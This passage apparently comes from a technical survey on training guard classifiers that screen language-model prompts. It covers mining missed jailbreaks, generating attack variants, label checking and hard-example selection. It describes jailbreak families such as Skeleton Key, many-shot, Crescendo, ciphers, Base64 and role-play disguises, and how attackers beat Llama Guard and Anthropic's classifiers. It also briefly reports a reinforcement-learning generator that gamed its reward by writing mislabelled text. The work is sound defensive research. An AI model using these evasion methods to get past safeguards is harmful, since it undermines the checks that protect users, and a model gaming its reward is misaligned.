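This is a large effect for 5% of the data, but the first row exaggerates it. The threshold was 0.5 in both cases, and the model trained without the reports flagged almost nothing, harmless or harmful. A lower threshold would have caught some of the attacks it missed. The last row, which does not depend on the threshold, shows a real but smaller loss.

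Leaving out the reports weakened the model most against attacks that add a machine-optimised string of gibberish to a plainly stated request. Without the reports, between 85% and 96% of these got through. For attacks rewritten in fluent English, the success rate rose only from 11.6% to 31.9%. Silverstein and colleagues take this as evidence that human researchers supply novel attacks that synthetic data lacks. But researchers published the best-known gibberish method in 2023, and 0DIN's reports include attacks of that style. The reports may have supplied a kind of attack that was missing from this particular mixture of public data, in which case a few thousand public examples might have done the same. The experiment can't settle this, since it compares only two training runs, in English, using data that outsiders cannot inspect.

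Bounty hunters also look for attacks that earn a reward, so they are unlikely to report a scam in a regional dialect that fools f but that no bounty programme would pay for. Because 0DIN rewards attacks on chat models, a developer whose f is a guard has to run every reported attack through f and keep only those it fails to flag.

### Disagreement between two classifiers

Real traffic contains attacks that no red team would think of, but nobody can read all of it. To narrow the search, the developer can run a second classifier beside f on the same requests and look at those the two classify differently.

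| | f flags | f passes |
|---|---|---|
| Second classifier flags | Probably harmful | Possible misses, for people to judge |
| Second classifier passes | Possible false alarms, for people to judge | Unexamined |

People have to judge the disagreements because most of them will be mistakes by the second classifier. Suppose 500 of 100,000 requests are harmful, f misses 100 of these, and the second classifier catches 60 of the 100. If its false positive rate is 2%, it also flags about 2,000 harmless requests. Assuming f passes nearly all of those, only about 3% of the disagreements are real misses. A guard trained on all of them would learn mainly from harmless text labeled harmful. Reviewers can save time by starting with the requests the second classifier is most confident about.

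*Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between safety checks to find gaps in its rules, without any human review. The system runs a set of specific safety rules, written as prompts for a language model, alongside one general safety check. When the general check fires and no specific rule does, the system records a gap, has an attacker model generate variations, and edits the rules or writes new ones. On 100 conversations, it found 8 gaps, generated 24 test cases and made 5 updates, and F1 rose from 86% to 93%.

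Lattice uses the general check to correct the specific rules, whereas targeted training needs the reverse. The procedure is otherwise the same and has the same weak points. Lattice treats a false alarm from the general check as a gap. The same small model, GPT-4o mini, ran the rules, the general check and the attacker, so their errors probably overlap a good deal. According to the published algorithm, the scores before and after come from the conversations in which the system looked for gaps, so the improvement on new conversations could be smaller.

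### Detecting unusual inputs

The fourth method looks for inputs that differ from anything in the guard's training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) began with a small test of Llama Guard, which blocked 72% of 100 plain harmful prompts. It blocked 50% of them when they were rewritten with a role-play template, 20% when they were hidden in program code, and 12% when they were written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits.

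Their own guard is a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 137 million parameters. They trained it on about 19,000 short safe and unsafe prompts, with an extra term in the loss that teaches it to separate ordinary prompts from jailbreaks. In use, it handles each new prompt as follows:

1. It averages the vectors that its second-to-last layer produces for the prompt's tokens. The result, v, is a list of numbers that represents the whole prompt.
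2. It measures how far v lies from the safe training prompts and from the unsafe ones. For a class c with average vector μ_c, the distance is d_c = √( (v − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_c) ), where the matrix Σ describes how the training vectors spread around their averages.
3. It takes the smaller of the two distances. If this exceeds a threshold, the prompt is out of distribution, meaning unlike both classes.
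4. An out-of-distribution prompt triggers an update. The guard trains on that prompt by adjusting a small set of added parameters, while the original ones stay fixed. Ordinary prompts trigger nothing.

If the vector were a single number, d_c would be its distance from the average in standard deviations. The matrix extends this to many dimensions, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where the training prompts vary little. The threshold that worked best was the 99th percentile of the training prompts' own distances.

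Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 1,050 attacks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts. It recognised 95.5% of the attacks as unusual, with an F1 of 96.1%. The reported precision implies roughly 30 false alarms among the ordinary prompts. They then updated the guard on each type of attack, one prompt at a time, and tested it on 50 other prompts of that type. It reached its best result after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard under the same procedure. The number of updates ranged from 2 to 38, and Base64 and translation into Zulu were among the slowest. After the updates, the guard still had an F1 of about 85% on ordinary prompts, against 80% for the larger Llama Guard, though these prompts came from the same dataset as AdaptiveGuard's training data.

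These results are good, but the test left out the main difficulty, which is distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts that are also unusual. Yang and colleagues updated the guard only on attacks that the detector had correctly identified, so "unsafe" was always the right label. In real traffic, unusual prompts also come from customers who write in Zulu or paste in code, and a guard that trains on these prompts as attacks could be blocking Zulu within a few updates. The test on ordinary English prompts would not reveal this. A person has to label the unusual inputs before the guard trains on them, which makes the process slower than the figure of two updates suggests.

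The method also does little for new harm in ordinary wording, such as the question about a newly banned stimulant, because its distance from the training data will be small. (Sangfor, a security company, also uses a novelty score for its commercial guard.)

### The limit set by the finder

An attack never enters the training data if the automatic finder, such as the second classifier or the distance score, also misses it. In the example with 100,000 requests, the second classifier catches 60 of f's 100 misses, and the other 40 remain in the unexamined cell among about 97,000 harmless requests. If the developer builds the test set the same way, it also lacks those 40, so a guard that catches all 60 known misses will show 100% recall while still letting the other 40 through.

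Random checks of the unexamined requests are of limited help. A sample of 1,000 would contain 0.4 of the missing attacks on average, so most samples would contain none. Finding none would show, with 95% confidence, only that harmful requests make up less than about 0.3% of the cell, and that limit is seven times the true share in this example.

Comparing the results of two finders gives a rough estimate of how many misses exist in total. If one finds 60 misses, another finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists, they have found 70 between them. If the finders err independently, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75, which leaves 5 undiscovered. But language models tend to share errors, and when they do, the true total is higher, so the estimate is best read as a minimum. It is more informative when the finders work in different ways, such as a classifier and a bounty programme, because people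 can report attacks that every classifier misses.

### Telling a pattern from scattered errors

Some of the misses that people confirm will be one-off mistakes, and training on those does little to help the guardian model catch future attacks. The developer needs to find groups of similar misses. This is easy in red-team data, because the team knows which technique and topic it used for each prompt and can count misses by both.

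Misses from traffic or bounty reports need clustering. An embedding model turns each text into a vector so that similar texts lie close together, and a clustering algorithm then groups the vectors. Ordinary embeddings tend to reflect topic, so the same disguise on ten topics may end up in ten clusters. A model trained to compare attacks helps. 0DIN had already trained one to help its staff spot duplicate submissions, and SusFactor grew out of it.

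A minimum cluster size keeps out groups that arise by chance. Suppose f misses 10% of attacks at random, and the developer sorts the attacks into 200 groups of four. The chance that f misses at least three in a given group is about 0.4%, so at least one such group will probably appear. With groups of 20, the chance that f misses at least half is below one in 100,000. Ten misses is therefore a reasonable minimum for a first pass, and the developer can return to smaller clusters when there is more data.

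Someone then has to read samples from each cluster. The expert-advice prompts in BELLS would pass any test of cluster size, since every chat model missed most of them. But GPT-4, which helped label the set, flagged only 30% of these prompts when it acted as judge, so the cluster may reflect an unclear policy, which more training won't fix, more than a weakness in the models. When a cluster depends on local usage, as with Llama Guard's misses in Taiwan, the reader needs local knowledge.

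The last step is to estimate how often f misses this kind of attack. The cluster itself can't give a rate because it contains only misses. The developer has to collect or write fresh attacks of the same kind, run them through f and count. For a share p missed out of n, the Wilson interval, which Waibl and colleagues use for their rates on plain requests, gives a range of plausible values:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

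where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three misses out of four give a range from 30% to 95%, which says very little. Ninety out of 100 give 83% to 94%. If the whole range lies well above f's overall miss rate, the miss is systematic.

The formula assumes that the attacks are independent, and rewritten attacks often aren't. BET's 9,069 prompts come from only 11 requests, and Waibl and colleagues widened their recall intervals to allow for this. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of versions of each request and r is the correlation between their results. If the 100 attacks were ten versions each of ten requests, with a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about 18 independent attacks, and the range would widen to between 69% and 97%. Adding ten more requests would narrow the range much more than adding ten more versions of the existing ones.

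## Turning a few missed attacks into a labelled training set

A confirmed cluster may contain only ten or twenty misses, and a guard trained on those alone will probably memorise them. The developer therefore uses them as templates for thousands of new examples. When the misses share a disguise, such as the scene from a novel, the developer describes the disguise and applies it to other harmful requests. For example, the developer might replace a request about breaking into an email account with one about forged prescriptions or stolen card numbers, still written as a scene. When the misses share a topic, such as a newly banned stimulant, the developer keeps the topic and varies the wording. Someone then has to check that each new text still asks for something harmful, label it, and remove near-copies.

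### From one attack to a thousand

This approach goes back to *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). They argued that no defence has stopped every attack, so developers should aim to block a whole attack family soon after seeing its first example. They tested the idea on six families, each in an original and an altered version.

| Attack family | Original version | Altered version |
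|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A model rewords the request until it works | Adds translated and misspelled words |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks for a warning in place of a refusal | Adds a second instruction |
| Many-shot | Starts with many examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Encodes the turns |
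| Cipher | Encodes the request in one of two ways | Uses Morse code |

The team ran the attacks on 100 harmful requests to get training examples, on another 100 to test the original versions, and on 100 more to test the altered versions. To generate each variant, they showed Llama-3.1-70B one successful attack, asked it to summarise the strategy, and had it use that strategy in a new attack for a different request. They made 1,000 variants per family. The guard was Llama-Guard-2-8B, which screened requests to three chat models. The team compared five ways of using the variants.

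| Defence | How it uses the variants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Trains the guard on them and on harmless prompts | Best on both versions |
| Regex | A model writes text-matching rules for them | Strong on the original versions, much weaker on altered ones |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on text vectors | Also much weaker on altered versions |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the guard the five most similar attacks with each request | Loses less on altered versions |
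| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder to the user's request | Gains little from more variants |

With one observed attack per family, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the original versions and more than 15-fold on the altered ones. Peng and colleagues set the new threshold to keep refusals of ordinary requests at about the same rate as before, so the guard did not get these results simply by flagging more of everything.

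Fine-tuning with no variants left an average attack success rate of 12% across both versions, while fine-tuning with 1,000 variants per family left about 1.3%. The team repeated examples in the smaller sets until every set was the same size, so the gain came from variety. Using a stronger model to generate the variants helped less. The team tried generators with 8 to 405 billion parameters, and attack success was about 40% lower with the strongest than with the weakest, though some larger models did worse than smaller ones. A developer with a limited budget should probably generate more variants before paying for a stronger generator.

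Later projects also update the guard quickly but get their data from different sources. In AdaptiveGuard, Yang and colleagues update the guard directly on each unusual prompt. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a Sangfor system that monitors live traffic and starts an update when it confirms a new kind of miss.

### Checking that the harm survived

Generated variants can lose the harmful request, and Peng and colleagues give some examples. For a request about making a bomb, the generator wrote an attack that asks for a device to warn a community of emergencies. For a request about hacking into a network, it wrote a string of numbers that decodes to a muddled question about secure access. Another variant, which the paper presents as faithful, was supposed to concern identity theft but asks about suicide. It is still harmful, so its label is correct, but the developer no longer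 knows which harms the set covers. The paper describes no step for removing failed variants, and the guard apparently trained on them as attacks.

People also lose the harmful request when they try to get past a guard. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a guard that Anthropic tested in a bug-bounty programme. They ran a sample of the participants' prompts on a model with no safety training, and only about 16% drew an answer with at least half the expected harmful detail. They suggest that participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the guard.

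For their later test prompts, they used a check that also suits training data:

1. A model trained to help with anything, and never to refuse, answers the plain harmful request.
2. The same model answers the disguised version.
3. A second model compares the answers, and the team drops the disguised version if they have too little in common.

Sharma and colleagues recommend a similar check for machine-written training attacks and warn that poor attacks can make a guard worse. They add that controlled experiments do not support all of their practical advice. If the answering model cannot decode a cipher, its answer will be useless, and the check will lead the developer to discard an attack that might work on a stronger model.

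Many developers don't have a model that answers without refusing, and few will want to store answers to dangerous questions. They can instead read a random sample of variants. If 15 out of 100 have lost their intent, the Wilson interval for the true share is 9% to 23%, which is high enough to justify rewriting the generator's instructions and starting again.

### Removing near-duplicates

A generator that writes 1,000 variants will repeat itself. The usual measure of overlap between two texts, with A and B as their sets of words, is

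J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity, J, of two attacks is the number of different words they share divided by the number of different words in both together. It can be misleading for disguised attacks, because the disguise is often much longer than the request. Suppose a scene has 90 different words and the request inside it has 10. Two attacks with the same scene and entirely different requests have J = 90 / 110, or 0.82. Two copies of one attack that differ in five words have J = 95 / 105, or 0.90. A developer who removes duplicates above a threshold of 0.8 would treat both pairs as duplicates, even though the first pair contains two different requests.

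Comparing the requests separately from the disguises is safer. The developer can remove near-identical requests in the same disguise. Different requests in an identical disguise are worth keeping, but only up to a limit, because a guard trained on one scene hundreds of times may learn its sentences. Word overlap also misses paraphrases, which the developer can find by comparing embedding vectors.

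Duplicates do the most damage when they appear in both the training and test data. All variants of one request should go in the same set. Peng and colleagues did this by using different requests in each set.

### Paired harmless examples

The steps so far produce only attacks, but the training set also needs paired harmless examples. Suppose a dataset contains 100 harmful requests written as scenes from a novel and 100 plain harmless questions. A model could label all 200 correctly by flagging every scene or by flagging every harmful request, so these examples don't show which rule is right.

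| | Number | Flag every scene | Flag every harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in scenes | 100 | All correct | All correct |
| Plain harmless questions | 100 | All correct | All correct |
| **Accuracy without pairs** | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless requests in scenes | 100 | All wrong | All correct |
| **Accuracy with pairs** | 300 | 67% | 100% |

Without the paired harmless examples, the loss cannot distinguish between the two rules. The guard will tend to learn to recognise a scene, because that is easier than finding the harm inside it, which the reference model f failed to do. It would then block novelists' harmless scenes. Adding 100 harmless scenes, such as one in which a character resets her own forgotten password, increases the loss for a guard that flags every scene.

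Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe the problem with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. They write that a model can rely on a surface feature φ when

I(φ; label) ≫ I(intent; label)

Taken literally, this cannot happen when the labels are correct, because intent then determines the label and no other feature can reveal more about it. But a tie is enough to cause trouble, and in the first 200 examples above, form and intent each carry 1 bit of information about the label. With the pairs added, intent carries 0.92 bits and form only 0.25. If the developer also adds 100 plain harmful questions, form carries 0 bits.

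The training set needs some harmless examples with the same form as the attacks, some with the same topic, and preferably many with both. If the harmless examples are all plain questions about email security, they share only the topic, and the guard could learn to flag every scene. Adding love scenes would prevent that, but if every harmful scene involves computers, the guard can still learn to flag scenes that mention computers.

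Real guards do learn such rules. Li and colleagues tested five small prompt-injection guards on harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore", then tested them again with those words removed.

| Guard | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with attack words flagged | The same prompts without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
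| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison, because the ordinary prompts are different texts. The attack words explain most of ProtectAI's false alarms but few of Lakera's, so Lakera's guard must be reacting to something else in these prompts. Broad guards do better on this kind of test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts with one attack word and 10.6% of those with three, while Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%.

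Position in the prompt may be a cue, as well as words. Li and colleagues also tested chat models that developers had trained to resist injection, and put two harmless exam questions in each prompt. One Llama model refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, probably because the attacks in its training data usually came late in the prompt.

The harmless prompts with attack words come from *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), which also describes a way to find the words that mislead a particular guard. After ordinary training, Li and Liu gave the guard every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the guard flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these tokens, and added them to the training data. The finished guard's accuracy averaged over 83% across attacks, harmless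 prompts, and harmless prompts with attack words, which Li and Liu report as 30.8% above the best open competitor. The competitors had trained on other data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the 1,000 sentences. The method also finds only single tokens, so it would miss a bias against scenes.

*CAPTURE* (2025) describes harmless prompts that use attack words in a realistic setting, such as an assistant for film or stock questions. The setting matters because a model trained on pairs that are too narrow can learn a different shortcut. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examined SecAlign, a defence whose training included harmless security documents marked as safe. SecAlign refused 3% to 7% of harmless texts that used attack words in general contexts, but 45% to 65% of those that combined the words with security terms. The percentages are rough because there were only 61 test texts,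 but the gap is too wide to be chance.

This is also the main weakness of *Rapid Response*. Its harmless training data was ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, after two filters removed inappropriate ones. Few of these would resemble a cipher or a half-finished program. The team also measured over-blocking on WildChat, so they would have missed it if the guard had learned to flag all Morse code. Peng and colleagues suspect that the low refusal rate is partly due to the guard getting used to WildChat. The 240-fold reduction is real, but it doesn't show whether the guard learned to recognise harmful requests or only six ways of disguising them.

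### Starting from written rules

*Rapid Response* needs an attack to copy. Sharma and colleagues instead began with a constitution, a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For their chemical-weapons guard, the harmful list covers subjects such as acquiring and producing banned chemicals, and the harmless list covers subjects such as school chemistry and cooking. They built the training data in stages:

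1. A model without refusals wrote requests for every category on both lists, and then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removed refusals that had slipped in.
3. The team multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several changes.
4. They added a fixed pool of harmless requests written by contractors.

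Anthropic trained two small classifiers on this data, one for requests and one for answers, and placed them around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to the company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the jailbreak success rate on 10,000 machine-written attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase small enough to be due to chance, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

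These are strong results with some reservations. The 10,000 attacks target only ten questions, so they count as far fewer independent tests. The team also chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in what appears to be the same dataset. In a public trial that February, 339 people who had got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the system, and one entry found a single method that worked on all eight questions. Successful attackers used role-play, ciphers and harmless words in place of dangerous ones, even though the training data included jailbreak styles. (Anthropic redesigned the classifiers in 2026.)

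The harmless list was as important as the harmful one. Adding the data generated from it improved robustness by more than 40% compared with using the contractors' pool alone. Harmless examples help because a guard that confuses cooking with chemical weapons needs a high threshold to keep false alarms low, and a high threshold lets attacks through. The paired harmless examples include harmless chemistry, crimes that have nothing to do with chemistry, and phrases that reuse words from the harmful list, such as "purification of natural gas" or "increasing concentration when working". Removing any of the main groups made the guard worse.

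A constitution can cover a harm before anyone has tried it, so it suits new harms in ordinary wording. Observed misses supply disguises that its writers would not think of. Examples generated from a constitution are also not targeted at f's weaknesses, so f will already handle many of them. A developer can combine the two methods by generating examples from rules and keeping mostly those that f gets wrong. Sharma and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they picked examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had misjudged and put them in the same model's prompt. More examples helped, but the model still did not match the smaller classifiers trained on the full data.

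### Getting the labels right

A variant of a known attack can take its label from the original request. If a model or a person has judged the plain question about email accounts harmful, every disguised version that passes the intent check is also harmful and doesn't need to be judged separately. This also avoids relying on a labelling model that misses the same attacks as f. If f misses 800 of 1,000 variants and the labelling model repeats 90% of those mistakes, 720 attacks enter the training data labelled harmless.

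The method fails when f misjudges even the plain request, as with the banned stimulant. Labelling those examples requires a person who knows the subject, or at least a model given the relevant facts.

Intent that gets lost in generation also produces wrong labels, and the number of paired harmless examples decides how much harm these do. Suppose 150 of 1,000 scenes have lost their harmful request but keep the label "harmful". A guard that reads them properly will see harmless scenes, and will estimate the risk of such scenes from the labels it has seen:

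| Correctly labelled harmless scenes added | Share of all harmless scenes labelled harmful | At a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 / 150 = 100% | Flags harmless scenes |
| 100 | 150 / 250 = 60% | Flags harmless scenes |
| 1,000 | 150 / 1,150 = 13% | Passes harmless scenes |

Borderline cases are harder, because there may be no correct answer until somebody sets a policy. A request for the symptoms of nerve-gas poisoning could come from a nurse. If each annotator decides alone, the guard learns a mixture of their opinions. The person responsible for the policy should decide such cases and write the decision down, so that the next annotator can apply it. Sharma and colleagues' instructions, for example, require the guard to flag every attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the content. The rule blocks some harmless puzzles, but everyone labels them the same way.

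Examples that remain in dispute are better left out. Sharma and colleagues dropped their automated red-teaming data from the later version because its supposedly benign requests came too close to the harmful categories and added noise. A harmless example paired with an attack should therefore share its form and topic, but a reader who knows the policy should see at once that it is harmless. Leaving out disputed examples also means that the guard isn't trained on such cases. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam set and 26% in a graduate-level one. Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the classifiers' limited ability in difficult chemistry, because larger classifiers did better.

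Models asked to label harmful text can refuse. In Anthropic's public trial, a version of Claude graded the answers and refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall, but 10% on one of the eight questions. The company estimates that a rerun would have changed only 0.26% of all results. In a training set, the same behaviour would remove far more examples from some topics than from others, so the developer should count refusals by topic.

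Some developers let the guard label its own new data. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that a detector trained on one month of human labels got worse over the next nine months, but that regularly retraining it on its own labels let it adapt, because attacks changed slowly. This would not fix a systematic miss, because the guard would label the whole class of attacks harmless each time and become more confident in its mistake.

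Languages that the generator handles poorly combine several of these problems. The failed cipher in *Rapid Response* produced text that looked like an encoded attack but had lost its meaning. A generator with weak Thai may similarly turn a threat into a stilted sentence that no Thai speaker would write, or replace a local insult with its dictionary meaning. If the checking model is also weak in Thai, it may accept stilted examples that read like translated English and reject real slang that it doesn't understand. The guard then learns to catch translated attacks but misses the ones that people write.

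Translating the text back into English does not reliably expose this, because a literal translation reads normally once it is back in English. Native speakers need to write some of the original examples and read a sample of the variants. The developer should also record how many variants pass the checks in each language. If 900 of 1,000 pass in English and 300 in Thai, the finished set has three times as many English examples as Thai ones, and the remaining Thai examples are probably the easiest.

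## Choosing which examples to train on and how to weight them

A finished training set may hold thousands of examples, but the guard will already classify many of them correctly and learn little from them. Developers therefore concentrate training on hard examples, which the current guard gets wrong or classifies with low confidence. However, the hardest examples include mislabeled ones as well as the attacks the guard most needs to learn.

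### Error, loss and low confidence

A developer can pick hard examples by error, loss or low confidence. The ten invented examples below show how these methods differ. The third column gives p, the probability that the guard assigns to the example's label, whether or not the label is correct. The loss is −ln p.

| Example | Label | p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question about making a bomb | Harmful | 98% | 0.02 |
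| Question about baking bread | Harmless | 95% | 0.05 |
| Plain question about breaking into an email account | Harmful | 92% | 0.08 |
| Algebra homework | Harmless | 90% | 0.10 |
| Love scene from a novel | Harmless | 74% | 0.30 |
| Scene that asks how to forge a prescription | Harmful | 55% | 0.60 |
| Scene in which a character resets her own password | Harmless | 41% | 0.90 |
| Scene that asks how to break into an email account | Harmful | 25% | 1.40 |
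| Question about cleaning an oven (wrong label) | Harmful | 7% | 2.60 |
| Where to buy a newly banned stimulant, by brand name | Harmful | 2% | 3.95 |

With a threshold of 50%, the guard misclassifies the last four. Loss also ranks them by how far the guard's score is from the label. Selecting for low confidence, say scores between 40% and 60%, would pick only the prescription and password scenes.

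Selecting examples by low confidence needs no labels, so a developer can use it to decide which traffic people should read. But it skips anything the guard is confidently wrong about, and systematic misses are often of that kind. For example, the guard is almost certain that the stimulant question is harmless. Selecting by error or by loss picks up this question, but it also picks up the oven question, where the guard is right and the label is wrong.

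### Why the hardest examples are often mislabelled

As a guard improves, wrong labels account for a larger share of its apparent errors, so a developer can trust the list of errors less. Suppose 2% of 10,000 examples have the wrong label and the guard judges 95% of all examples correctly. It will disagree with about 490 of the correct labels and 190 of the 200 wrong ones, so 28% of its apparent errors are label mistakes. If the guard improves to 99%, it will disagree with 98 correct labels and 198 wrong ones, and the share rises to 67%.

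In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) checked some of these disagreements on public test sets. They sampled cases where their guard's verdict differed from the label and had three people relabel them. With the corrected labels, their largest guard's F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9. The corrected score overstates the guard's quality, because the annotators saw its verdicts and explanations, and the team rechecked only cases that had been scored as its errors. GPT-4o, told to reason step by step, gained only 3.3 points from the same corrections. But the test sets evidently contain many doubtful labels, and several of these sets come from the same collections as popular training sets.

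Removing the hardest examples can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained image classifiers to withstand small malicious changes to pixels. When they removed the hardest 10,000 of 50,000 training images, accuracy under attack rose from 51.8% to 53.4%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Accuracy under attack also began to fall when they removed more than about a fifth of the images.

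They recommend keeping the hard examples and softening their labels. An image labelled "cat" then counts as probably a cat, with more doubt for harder images. A guard's developer could do the same with the oven question to reduce the influence of its wrong label. There is little reason to copy the one-fifth limit, though, because fine-tuning a guard on written attacks is closer to ordinary training, without the pixel changes. In ordinary training, a classifier that saw only the 10,000 hardest images did almost as well as one that saw only the 10,000 easiest (77.6% against 78.5%).

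### Dropping the top fifth

A team at Apple used the same proportion for a guard. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, describe this procedure:

1. Train a small classifier with 300 million parameters on the available data.
2. Calculate its loss on every training example and sort the examples.
3. Drop the 20% with the highest loss, as probable outliers.
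4. From the rest, keep those with above-average loss, which the team calls "hard but learnable".
5. Fine-tune a larger language model, with 7 billion parameters, on the examples kept.
6. Have the larger model write 10,000 new examples, and train the small classifier further on them.

The selected examples thus train the generator, and the guard gets the generator's imitations of them.

In the table of ten examples, step 3 drops the oven and stimulant questions. Step 4 keeps examples whose loss exceeds what the paper calls "the dataset's average", which could mean the average of all ten examples or of the remaining eight. The average of all ten is 1.00, which would keep only the email scene. The average of the remaining eight is 0.43, which would also keep the prescription and password scenes.

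Either way, the rule deletes the stimulant question. If the set had 500 questions like it, they would probably all fall in the top fifth of losses, and the rule would delete the examples of the failure that targeted training is meant to fix. Ilin and colleagues chose the 20% cutoff as a rule of thumb and suggest refining it. It would be safer to compare losses within clusters of similar examples. One very high loss in a cluster that the guard otherwise handles well suggests a wrong label, whereas high losses across a cluster suggest a systematic miss or a disputed policy. In both cases, somebody should read the examples before deleting them.

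The results were mixed. The table includes AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds at once.

| Data for the small classifier | ToxicChat F1 | ToxicChat AUPR | WildGuard F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | 0.686 | 0.737 | 0.818 |
| Plus examples from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 | 0.848 |
| Plus examples from a rewarded generator | 0.566 | 0.776 | not reported |
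| After a second round of rewards | 0.470 | 0.694 | not reported |

The fine-tuned generator's examples improved the WildGuard score but cut F1 on ToxicChat by 0.11. AUPR on ToxicChat rose, which means the classifier got better at ranking prompts by harm, so a new threshold might have recovered some of the lost F1. The experiments didn't compare the selected examples with a random sample of the same size, so any 10,000 extra examples might have produced the WildGuard gain.

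The last two rows come from reinforcement learning, in which the generator earns a reward for text on which the classifier has a high loss. The generator soon learned to write unsafe text when the prompt called for safe text, and safe text when the prompt called for unsafe text. The classifier judged many of these texts correctly but still had a high loss because the labels were wrong. Rewarding difficulty therefore also rewards mislabelling, unless something other than the classifier checks the labels.

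Other ablations in the paper support cleaning the data rather than prioritising difficult examples. Removing training examples whose loss stayed high after repeated training raised F1 from 0.492 to 0.589 on ToxicChat and from 0.829 to 0.867 on WildGuard. Adding 100,000 synthetic examples to the original data raised AUPR on ToxicChat from 0.442 to 0.666, but adding a million raised it only to 0.565.

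The best ToxicChat result came from keeping only synthetic examples whose embeddings were close to those of real ToxicChat prompts. F1 reached 0.77, compared with 0.55 when training on all one million unfiltered examples. This filter fits the guard to the kind of data in the test, so the gain may not carry over to other tests. But an operator who knows what traffic a guard will face could select training examples that resemble it.

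### Training on right and wrong verdicts

Liu and colleagues built a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They first trained it on 127,000 labelled examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o. To find hard examples, they then had it judge each training example several times, with some randomness in its output. They counted an example as hard if the guard judged it correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others.

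For each hard example they took one right output and one wrong output, and trained the guard to prefer the right one. The method is a form of direct preference optimisation, with the loss

−α · ln σ(A − B)

Here A measures how much more probable the right output has become since the start of this stage, and B measures the same for the wrong output. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as the guard moves towards the right output and away from the wrong one. The weight α is larger for examples with more wrong verdicts:

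α = 1 + Norm(number wrong − number right)

Norm scales the difference to between −0.2 and 0.2, so the weights favour harder examples only slightly. If the scaling is linear and the guard judges each example four times, an example with three wrong verdicts gets a weight of 1.2 and one with a single wrong verdict gets 0.8.

The team also collected hard examples from three more guards, trained on different parts of the data. The table gives F1 averaged over three tasks: judging prompts, judging answers and recognising refusals.

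| Training | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, same data sources | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| With written reasoning | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Plus the guard's own hard examples | 81.5 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| Plus hard examples from the other guards | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the reasoning. Hard examples added at most a point, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the weights from that of the preference training. For the largest guard, the gain from reasoning is smaller than it looks, because a version trained on WildGuard's labels alone scored 78.9. With reasoning, the largest guard also writes about 260 tokens per query instead of 17 and takes 2.6 times as long.

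This way of choosing examples leaves out many systematic misses, since an example that the guard gets wrong every time has no correct output to prefer. If the guard has a 2% chance of recognising the stimulant question, four attempts will include a correct verdict only about 8% of the time. The extra guards help if they fail on different inputs, but they share most of their training data. To fix a confident miss, a developer would do better to start with ordinary training on labelled examples and switch to preference training once the guard sometimes gets such examples right.

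### Correcting what happens inside the guard

Another approach leaves the guard's own parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-Guard*, added an adapter that corrects the vectors representing the input text:

x′ = x + γΔ(x)

In this formula, x is the original vector, Δ is a small neural network that computes a correction, and γ controls the correction's size. Training starts with γ near zero, so at first the guard behaves as before. Further small additions, placed at intervals through the guard's layers, adjust which words it gives weight to. Together they add less than 0.1% to the number of parameters.

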